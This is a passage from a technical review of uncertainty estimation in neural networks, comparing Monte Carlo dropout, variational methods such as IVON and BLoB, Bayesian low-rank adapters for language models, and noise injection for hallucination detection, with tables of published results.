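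| | Bayesian | 0.892 | 0.935 | 0.964 | 0.926 |
| Nearest neighbour | ordinary | 0.860 | 0.854 | 0.922 | 0.818 |
| | Bayesian | 0.846 | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.813 |
| Nearest neighbour with classes | ordinary | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.940 | 0.903 |
| | Bayesian | 0.904 | 0.938 | 0.964 | 0.909 |

#### Where the advantage comes from

When the ordinary network was trained on 500 digits, its entropy was worse than chance at distinguishing digits from Omniglot, a collection of characters from 50 alphabets. The AUROC was 0.145, so the network was usually more certain about the Omniglot characters than about digits. Such a network has overfitted badly, and almost any regularisation might help.

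The result with 5,000 digits is more convincing because the two networks were almost equally accurate. The Bayesian network's entropy still scored 0.16 higher. However, Raina and Schmah tuned a mixture prior for the Bayesian network but describe the ordinary network's training as approximate maximum likelihood, so the comparison does not show how much well-chosen weight decay could narrow the gap.

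A better score can close much of the gap between the ordinary and Bayesian networks without any change to training. With 5,000 digits, the nearest-neighbour score with classes reached 0.940 on the ordinary network, compared with 0.956 for the Bayesian network's entropy. The Bayesian network still did slightly better when both used the same score.

On CIFAR-10, the advantage nearly disappeared. The best Bayesian score was 0.019 better than the ordinary network's equivalent, and it was better on all four unfamiliar data sets, but the Bayesian network was also 1.8 percentage points more accurate. Both networks started from pretrained weights, so neither had to learn its features from 5,000 images.

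In the digit experiments, Raina and Schmah trained the Bayesian network on a modified ELBO with the KL term multiplied by 0.1, which makes the sampled networks agree more than they would under the full objective. Inference took between 0.03 and 0.12 seconds for Bayesian methods and between 0.002 and 0.03 seconds for the others.

#### Logits against entropy and mutual information

Raina and Schmah conclude that scores based on logits tend to beat entropy and mutual information in Bayesian networks. The maximum logit beat both in all four columns. The nearest-neighbour score with classes did better than entropy on digits and slightly worse on CIFAR-10, while the plain nearest-neighbour score was worse than entropy everywhere, so the advantage does not extend to all logit-based scores. The maximum logit uses the overall level of the logits, which averaging over the sampled networks appears to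 make more reliable.

On CIFAR-10, mutual information, the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, separated textures from familiar images only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.564. The threshold that caught 95% of the textures also flagged 55% of the familiar images. These figures imply that a random texture scored lower than a random flagged familiar image at least three times out of four, so the sampled networks disagreed more about many familiar images than about most textures.

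Raina and Schmah attribute this to the prior, which was a plain Gaussian for CIFAR-10 and a mixture for MNIST. They may be right, but the two experiments also differed in their images, network and use of pretrained weights. Confirming the explanation would require changing only the prior.

### Dropout against post-hoc detectors

In a May 2026 preprint, Ray compared dropout with several post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10. All the networks were versions of an 18-layer residual network, and the dropout rate was 0.5. The unfamiliar inputs were images of house numbers, 50 classes from CIFAR-100, and random noise.

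The average AUROC over the three sets was 0.897 for nearest-neighbour distance, 0.887 for ODIN, 0.883 for a five-member ensemble, 0.880 for energy, 0.873 for dropout, 0.867 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.679 for Mahalanobis distance.

The ranking of the methods depends heavily on the noise images. Nearest-neighbour distance detected noise almost perfectly, scoring 0.991, while dropout scored 0.905. On the two sets of real photographs, the ensemble had the highest average, at 0.877. Dropout averaged 0.857, ahead of ODIN at 0.851, nearest neighbours at 0.850 and energy at 0.846. For a system more likely to receive photographs of unfamiliar objects than images from a faulty camera, the ranking on photographs is more relevant than the overall average.

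Neither ranking is a fair test of the random passes, because the networks differed in accuracy. The dropout network classified 93.0% of familiar images correctly, while the standard network used for the detectors classified 87.1% correctly. With the illustrative AUROC values of 0.9 for correctly classified images and 0.5 for misclassified ones, this difference alone would raise the dropout network's AUROC by about 0.024, more than three times dropout's overall lead over the softmax. Applying the softmax score to the dropout network with its masks switched off would have shown whether the random passes helped.

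The standard network may also have been undertrained. An ensemble of networks with the same design reached 95.3%, a larger improvement than averaging usually brings. Undertraining would have worsened the performance of every detector that relied on the standard network.

The preprint reports only one training run for most methods. For an early version of Ray's detector, average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085 across five runs, so a gap of 0.01 between two other methods could easily be chance. The final version had the highest average, 0.948, but it had trained on house-number images from the same collection as one of the test sets.

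Ray's network also applied dropout only before its last layer, the arrangement that did poorly in Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark. Dropout throughout the network might do better, but each prediction would take much more computation.

The different rankings that Gutbrod and colleagues found on natural photographs and medical images are another reason not to rely on a single benchmark.

### Activation patterns in regression

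Most post-hoc detectors need a classifier, but Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted one to regression and compared it with dropout and ensembles. Neural activation coverage measures how unusual the activity inside a trained network is:

1. For each familiar input, compute how far the network's prediction lies from its average prediction.
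2. Multiply each unit's output by the derivative of that distance with respect to the output, and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Record a histogram of these values for each unit.
4. For a new input, look up how common its values are, average over the units in each layer and add up the layers.
5. Use the reciprocal of the total as the uncertainty.

Franke and colleagues tested the methods on ten small regression data sets, using a network with three layers. They applied dropout after each layer and ran ten passes per input. The ensemble had ten members trained on resampled data. To create unfamiliar inputs, they raised every input variable by about four standard deviations. They measured the correlation between each method's uncertainty and a label that was 0 for familiar inputs and 1 for unfamiliar ones.

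Activation coverage had the highest correlation on six of the ten data sets. On a second test, which correlated uncertainty with squared error on familiar inputs, it had the lowest correlation on seven. Franke and colleagues consider this a strength because the score responds to unfamiliar inputs and not to ordinary errors. However, dropout or an ensemble would usually be better for identifying which predictions on familiar inputs to distrust.

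The OOD result needs more caution because Franke and colleagues tuned activation coverage's several settings on artificial inputs made the same way as the test inputs. These inputs are also so easy to spot that averaging each input's standardised variables would separate most of them from familiar data without any network.

Correlation is also a less suitable measure than AUROC. If a method assigns an uncertainty of 0 to two familiar inputs and uncertainties of 1 and 100 to two unfamiliar ones, it separates the two groups perfectly and its AUROC is 1, but the Pearson correlation between its uncertainties and the labels is only 0.59. Correlation can therefore make a method look worse than it is when its uncertainty grows very unevenly far from the data.

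### Catching errors in cough recordings

In *SECURE-AI*, a small preprint from October 2026, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues found that dropout gave higher uncertainty on average to right answers than to wrong ones in a cough-detection classifier. They ran 20 dropout passes on each of 12,161 recordings, and predictive entropy averaged 0.571 on right answers and 0.451 on wrong ones. When they kept only the half of the recordings with the lowest entropy, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 60.4%.

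By these figures, the confident half contained about 91% of all the errors, while the uncertain half was 96% correct. Confidence was therefore strongly related to accuracy, but in the wrong direction, which suggests a systematic bias in the classifier's probabilities.

The bias may come from the decision rule, under which the classifier reports a cough only if its probability exceeds 0.7. About 82% of the errors were false alarms, which therefore had fairly high probabilities and limited entropy. Many of the correct answers were for recordings without a cough, whose probabilities could be close to 0.5, where entropy is highest, and still fall below the threshold.

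The random passes probably did little to cause the inversion. Their average closely matched the ordinary output, so ordinary softmax entropy would presumably have been inverted too. Mutual information was nearly zero for both right and wrong answers, which means the passes gave nearly the same predictions. Solkhan and colleagues took the classifier ready-made from a laboratory and do not say whether it was trained with dropout. If it was not, the experiment tested injected dropout without the rescaling that Ledda and colleagues recommend.

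After temperature scaling with a new threshold, keeping the more confident half raised accuracy by more than 11 points over the baseline. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how inputs rank by entropy, so the improvement must come from the new threshold, a different definition of confidence, or both.

#### Distance as the alternative

Solkhan and colleagues had more success with Mahalanobis distance to the features of correctly detected coughs. Among recordings that the classifier labelled as coughs, the distance separated false alarms from real coughs with an AUROC of 0.86. Among the other recordings, it identified missed coughs with an AUROC of 0.82, because these lay closer to the reference coughs. Speech accounted for 61% of the false alarms that the researchers listened to, and short bursts such as spoken letters often caused confident errors that only the distance detected.

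The size of the advantage is unknown because no AUROC is reported for dropout on the same recordings. The result is still consistent with the general point that random forward passes cannot reveal an error that appears in all of them.

The distance was harder to use in practice than its AUROC suggests. A threshold of 39.5 gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 82.0% on the validation data but only 34.3% on the test data. Solkhan and colleagues had chosen the threshold using the same validation coughs from which they calculated the reference mean and covariance. Those coughs were therefore unusually close to the reference, at an average distance of 30.8, compared with 44.7 for new coughs. A distance detector needs separate examples for calculating the reference and choosing the threshold.

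### Main results compared

Lower is better for the Brier score and calibration error, and higher is better for AUROC.

| Study and measure | Dropout or Bayes by Backprop | Ordinary softmax | Strongest alternative listed | Main limit on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, damaged CIFAR-10, median Brier score | Dropout 0.349, variational 0.363 | 0.425 | Deep ensemble 0.299 | Variational method used a modified network |
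| Ovadia and colleagues, damaged ImageNet, median Brier score | Dropout 0.754 | 0.733 | Deep ensemble 0.667 | No search over settings |
| Raina and Schmah, 5,000 digits, AUROC | Bayesian entropy 0.956, maximum logit 0.964 | 0.794 (entropy) | Nearest neighbour with classes, ordinary network, 0.940 | Only the Bayesian network had a tuned prior |
| Raina and Schmah, CIFAR-10, AUROC | Bayesian entropy 0.912, maximum logit 0.926 | 0.905 (entropy) | Maximum logit, ordinary network, 0.907 | Accuracy differed by 1.8 points |
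| Ray (small preprint), CIFAR-10, AUROC | Dropout 0.873 | 0.867 | Nearest neighbour 0.897 | Accuracy differed by 5.9 points |
| Franke and colleagues (small study), ten regression data sets | Dropout or ensemble best on four | – | Activation coverage best on six | Tuned on the same kind of artificial inputs |
| Solkhan and colleagues (small preprint), error detection | Dropout entropy 0.451 on wrong answers, 0.571 on right ones | – | Mahalanobis distance, AUROC 0.86 for false alarms | No AUROC for dropout |
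| Prakash and colleagues (preprint), galaxies, calibration error | Prototype distances with dropout 0.0033 | 0.0095 | Prototype distances alone 0.0026 | Many clear-cut images |

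## Sampling weights in large pretrained models

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks with fewer than 50 million weights. A language model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and storing a standard deviation for each weight would double that. Such a model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and needs a forward pass for each token. A 200-token answer takes 200 passes, or 2,000 if the model generates a separate answer with each of ten draws of the weights.

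Dropout needs no extra parameters, but many language models train with little or none of it. Overfitting is a small risk when each piece of text appears in training only once. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that models trained this way had better language-modelling loss, grammar scores and question answering without dropout, and describes a trend towards removing it from large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a small recurrent network reached a validation loss of 5.9 without dropout and 6.5 with previously recommended dropout settings. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues say in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) that many popular language models include no dropout, so users have to check whether theirs does. Switching on random masks in a model trained without them is called dropout injection,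 and the variational argument for Monte Carlo dropout does not cover it.

Pretraining may also be the stage that benefits least from Bayesian methods. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that their advantages there are unclear, because the data sets are huge and the resulting models seem reasonably well calibrated. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller data set for a particular task, often spoils this calibration. For example, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that, on mathematics questions with diagrams, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 51.3% but raised the average negative log-likelihood from 1.75 to 4.76, so the model had become much more confident in its mistakes.

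### A variational optimiser at nearly the cost of Adam

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, train a mean-field Gaussian from scratch with an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). Bayes by Backprop learns each standard deviation from its own noisy gradient. IVON instead calculates it from an estimate of how sharply the loss curves in that weight:

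1. Draw the weights $w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$ and compute the gradient $\hat g$ of the average loss at $w$.
2. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h = \hat g\,(w-\mu)/\sigma^2$.
3. Update a running average $g$ of the gradients and a running average $h$ of the curvatures.
4. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\delta$, update the mean: $\mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta\,(g+\delta\mu)/(h+\delta)$.
5. For $N$ training examples, set $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{N(h+\delta)}$.

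The second step works because, where the loss curves upwards, the gradient tends to be larger at draws above the mean than at draws below it. For a smooth loss, the average of $\hat h$ over all draws equals the average second derivative.

In the earlier example with one weight and four observations, the procedure gives the exact posterior mean and standard deviation. The average loss is $(w-2)^2/2$, its second derivative is 1, and the prior gives $\delta=1/4$. The standard deviation is therefore $1/\sqrt{4\times1.25}=0.45$, and the mean settles at 1.6.

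A single curvature estimate can still be far off. At $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, a draw of $\epsilon=0.5$ gives $\hat g=-1.5$ and $\hat h=-0.75$, although the true curvature is 1. IVON therefore averages over a long period. With a typical decay factor $\beta$ of 0.99995, the running average covers roughly the last 20,000 steps. It also has an extra term that keeps the variance positive:

$$h \leftarrow \beta h + (1-\beta)\hat h + \frac{(1-\beta)^2(h-\hat h)^2}{2(h+\delta)}$$

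With this term, $h+\delta$ can shrink by at most half in one step, however negative $\hat h$ is. The method uses little more memory than Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, because Adam already stores two running averages for every weight. Shen and colleagues report nearly identical running times for the two.

#### Results on GPT-2 and photographs

Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 at three sizes on about 49 billion tokens, using either the variational method IVON or a version of Adam. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, where lower is better. Perplexity was 17.9 with IVON and 18.1 with Adam for the model with 125 million weights, 14.1 and 14.5 for 355 million, and 12.6 and 13.0 for 773 million. Averaging predictions over more than eight draws of the weights lowered perplexity further. These results show that variational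 training can work at this size, but perplexity does not measure whether the model was more uncertain where it was more likely to be wrong.

On ImageNet, most of IVON's gain in accuracy came from training, and most of its gain in calibration came from sampling. A 50-layer residual network trained by ordinary gradient descent had an accuracy of 76.6% and a calibration error of 0.038. Training with IVON and using only the mean weights gave 77.3% and 0.035. Averaging over 64 sampled sets of weights gave 77.5% and 0.022.

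Shen and colleagues compared IVON with Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop on CIFAR-10, using a 20-layer residual network. The last two columns give the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers and from pictures of flowers.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 91.9% | 0.040 | 0.867 | 0.863 |
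| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.053 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.008 | 0.880 | 0.878 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.008 | 0.892 | 0.890 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.6% | 0.014 | – | – |

IVON and Bayes by Backprop both fit a mean-field Gaussian, so some of Bayes by Backprop's poor record comes from how it trains. IVON was still less accurate than the ensemble, which took five training runs. An ensemble of five IVON networks was the most accurate, at 94.4%, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.029. An earlier version of that combination won a 2021 competition that compared each method's predictions with those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of specialised processors.

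### Distributions on a low-rank adapter

Few people can train a large model from scratch, so later work puts distributions only on the small part that fine-tuning changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_0$ has 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so each has 32,768 entries. Fine-tuning then trains 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the number of weights in $W_0$. *BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) adds a standard deviation for each entry of $A$ but none for $B$, which brings the total to 98,304 trained numbers. Bayes by Backprop on the full layer would train 33.6 million.

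Leaving $B$ without noise also makes training more stable. $B$ starts at zero, so the noise in $A$ has no effect at first and the model begins with exactly its pretrained behaviour. Noise in both matrices would disturb the outputs from the first step.

The independent entries of $A$ produce dependent weights in $W$. Suppose the rank is 1, two outputs have entries of 1 and 2 in $B$, and the entry of $A$ for one input has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The two weights from that input then change by 0.5 and 1.0 on average, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, and the changes are perfectly correlated. A mean-field Gaussian on the full layer cannot represent this correlation. However, the noise in $W$ is confined to the few directions that $B$ has learned.

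#### Faster learning of the standard deviations

BLoB computes each standard deviation as $\sigma=G^2$ from a trainable number $G$, instead of as $\log(1+\exp(\rho))$. This is meant to avoid the problem in Kim and Hospedales's settings, where the KL term could hardly increase a small standard deviation. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, and ignoring the constant that scales the KL term, that term raises a small $\sigma$ by about $\eta\sigma$ per step with $\log(1+\exp(\rho))$ and by about $4\eta$ with $G^2$. At $\sigma=0.01$, the step with $G^2$ is 400 times as large. BLoB also applies flipout to $A$ and adjusts the weight of the KL term during training.

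Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The calibration error was 0.290 for an ordinary adapter, 0.275 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.262 for Bayes by Backprop on the same matrix $A$. BLoB reduced the error to 0.206 with the means alone and to 0.096 with ten draws. Using the draws instead of the means lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 68.8%, about the same as the ordinary adapter's 69.1%. The gap between BLoB and Bayes by Backprop suggests that the training details matter a lot, but the comparison does not isolate any one of them.

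### Adding uncertainty to a finished adapter

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, start from an adapter that someone has already trained, and add as much noise as it tolerates:

1. Factor the trained matrix as $B=U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the numbers $d_i$ measure how strongly $B$ acts along each.
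2. Replace $B$ with $U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)$ and $A$ with $V^\top A$, which leaves their product unchanged.
3. Give every entry in row $i$ of the new $A$ a standard deviation of $s/d_i$, where $s$ is a single noise level for the whole model.
4. Search for the largest $s$ that keeps the loss on a reference data set within a tolerance, such as 0.3% of its original value.
5. Predict by averaging ten draws.

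Dividing by $d_i$ makes the noise equally strong in every direction the adapter uses. If $d$ is (2, 0.5) and $s$ is 0.01, the two rows get standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.02, and multiplying each row by its $d_i$ makes both 0.01.

Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this search gives the same noise level as variational inference with some weight on the KL term. The result is limited because the tolerance determines the KL weight, and nothing in the search identifies the tolerance that would correspond to the full ELBO. They also centre the prior on the fine-tuned weights, so the prior depends on the data. Because the method uses a single noise level, it cannot add less noise to well-determined weights than to poorly determined ones.

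The search, which needs no gradients, took 1,203 seconds on a data set of roughly 600 examples, compared with 338 seconds for ordinary fine-tuning. On roughly 10,000 examples, it took 1,452 seconds, compared with 6,489 for fine-tuning. Larger batches shortened the search.

#### Laplace approximation for adapters

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* applies the Laplace approximation to a trained adapter. Because adapters have so few parameters, the approximation can cover every adapted layer, in models about 100 times larger than those in earlier applications to language. The method then treats the logits as a linear function of the adapter's weights, so it can sample logits directly instead of running the model once per sample. Unlike the training-free search, it can give different weights different amounts of noise, but it needs gradients and much more memory.

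#### Comparison on Llama 3.1

The 2025 version of Shi and colleagues' paper compares these methods on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The chemistry columns show results for models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and then tested on college chemistry. NLL is the average negative log-likelihood. Lower values are better for both NLL and ECE.

| Method | ARC-Challenge, accuracy | ARC-Challenge, ECE | OpenBookQA, ECE | Chemistry, ECE | Chemistry, NLL |
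|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 81.1% | 0.164 | 0.098 | 0.325 | 1.91 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 81.6% | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.309 | 1.91 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 82.6% | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.189 | 1.40 |
| Laplace approximation | 80.0% | 0.093 | 0.089 | 0.145 | 1.27 |
| BLoB | 82.3% | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.167 | 1.34 |
| Training-free noise, ordinary adapter | 82.5% | 0.116 | 0.072 | 0.146 | 1.39 |
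| Training-free noise, BLoB's means | 83.3% | 0.065 | 0.027 | 0.185 | 1.36 |

Monte Carlo dropout barely improved on the ordinary adapter. It had its usual justification, because fine-tuning used the same random masks, but the masks affected only the adapter and left most of the model identical in every pass. This resembles the version of dropout in which Kim and Hospedales return a masked weight to its pretrained value.

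The training-free noise helped every adapter, but on familiar questions it worked much better on BLoB's means than on an ordinary adapter. So variational training still had an advantage, even without its learned standard deviations.

The chemistry results are weaker than they look, because the ordinary adapter with added noise scored an NLL of 1.39, the same as assigning 25% to each of the four possible answers. Most of the improvement came from reducing the models' unwarranted confidence, which is useful, but their probabilities were then little help in identifying the right answer. The test also measures calibration under dataset shift rather than OOD detection.

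### A 2026 benchmark with a simpler rival

Samplawski and colleagues tested these methods on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and on related models that also accept images. Some of them had earlier developed ScalaBL, a competing variational method that learns only one standard deviation per rank dimension, or eight per layer at rank 8.

On OpenBookQA, an ordinary adapter with temperature scaling was about as well calibrated as BLoB and training-free noise at all model sizes, and it needs only one forward pass per prediction. Samplawski and colleagues argue that such tests are too easy to reveal differences between the methods, because the pretrained model already answers most questions correctly. Fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8% on ARC-Challenge, but from 67.3% to 96.6% on a new task of choosing the formula that matches a plotted curve.

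The amount of training data mattered more than the choice of Bayesian method. When trained on few examples from Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than an ordinary adapter. The difference disappeared as the training set grew, as one would expect, since the posterior narrows with more data.

To test OOD behavior, Samplawski and colleagues added noise to medical images and asked a model with 8 billion weights questions about them. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, ordinary adapters still gave low-entropy predictions on the questions they got wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL, training-free noise and the Laplace approximation gave much higher entropy. Temperature scaling was again competitive. The plot covers only wrong answers, so it does not show that entropy could separate them from right ones.

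The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage in active learning on the formula task. Training began with ten labelled examples and added ten at a time. All the Bayesian methods except the Laplace approximation reached a better log-likelihood than the ordinary adapters. BLoB did about as well as Monte Carlo dropout, although BLoB had been much better calibrated in the standard tests. ScalaBL did especially well, and an ensemble of ten adapters was also strong.

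The methods that average ten full passes were all much slower than a single pass and ran at similar speeds. They needed no extra memory because the passes ran one after another. The Laplace approximation avoided repeated passes but was still slower than an ordinary adapter, and its memory use grew steeply with model size. Samplawski and colleagues recommend temperature scaling when calibration is the main goal, and Bayesian adapters mostly when the base model contains little knowledge of the subject and few examples are available.

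### Disagreement about tokens and about answers

In the multiple-choice tests, each answer is a single token, so draws that disagree about the token also disagree about the answer. In free text, different strings can have the same meaning. If five draws produce "Paris" and five produce "The capital is Paris", the entropy over exact strings is 0.693, as high as if the draws had split evenly between two cities, but the entropy over meanings is zero. Conversely, two long solutions to an arithmetic problem may share nearly every token and differ only in the final number.

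Meaning-level scores measure the entropy of answers after grouping them by meaning. For problems with a numerical result, Liu and colleagues count only the final answers. If three solutions end in 3, 3 and 4, the entropy is 0.64 with natural logarithms, however the steps are worded. For free-form answers, they use another language model to group texts with similar meanings, so grouping errors carry over into the uncertainty estimate.

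The weights also have to stay the same throughout an answer. The Bayesian probability of a whole answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ is

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int \Big[\prod_t p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,w)\Big]\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. The product is inside the integral, so each setting of the weights writes a complete answer. Drawing new weights for every token would let one network begin a calculation and another finish it.

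Even with fixed weights, language models usually choose each token at random from their predicted probabilities. Liu and colleagues treat the variation from this choice as aleatoric and the variation from changed weights as epistemic. The aleatoric label is doubtful for arithmetic, where each question has one right answer and the variation may itself be epistemic. But the two sources did behave differently, with a correlation of 0.58 between the answer entropies they produced across 1,319 school mathematics problems.

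### Catching false answers

Liu and colleagues tested whether random changes to a model help detect its wrong answers. For each of ten answers, they drew one random number between 0 and a limit $\alpha$ for each component of a layer's output. They added the same numbers at every token and in roughly the top third of the layers. They chose $\alpha$ on validation data, from values between 0.01 and 0.11. The table gives the AUROC of answer entropy for detecting questions where the most common answer was wrong, first with ordinary random token choice and then with the added noise.

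| Model | School mathematics | Common sense | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3 mini, 3.8 billion | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
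| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

The noise helped most in mathematics, where its effects can build up over a long calculation, and least on trivia questions with short answers. It did not reduce accuracy in the case Liu and colleagues examined most closely, where Llama 2 with 7 billion weights solved 23.6% of the mathematics problems without noise and 24.1% with it. The AUROC stopped rising at high sampling temperatures, but adding noise improved it, so choosing tokens more randomly was not a full substitute for the noise.

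Liu and colleagues describe the noisy models as samples from a stand-in for the posterior. However, the size of the noise does not depend on how well the training data determine each weight, so the method is closer to injected dropout. They did not compare it with dropout or with a variational adapter. Wang and colleagues did not test BLoB on generated text.

On the trivia questions, with Llama 2 at 7 billion weights, an entropy based on token probabilities and adjusted for answer length had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning. The scores were 0.793 and 0.757 without noise, and 0.799 and 0.772 with it. Grouping may help less on this test than it would with long answers, because short answers vary little in wording.

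Dropout can still be useful in a separate model that checks the answers. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies 20 dropout passes to a classifier based on DeBERTa-v3, which is much smaller than the language models that usually generate the answers. The classifier's accuracy at detecting false answers rose from 91.3% to 93.2%, eliminating about a fifth of its errors. Disagreement between passes reflects the classifier's uncertainty about its own output rather than the generating model's uncertainty about the answer.
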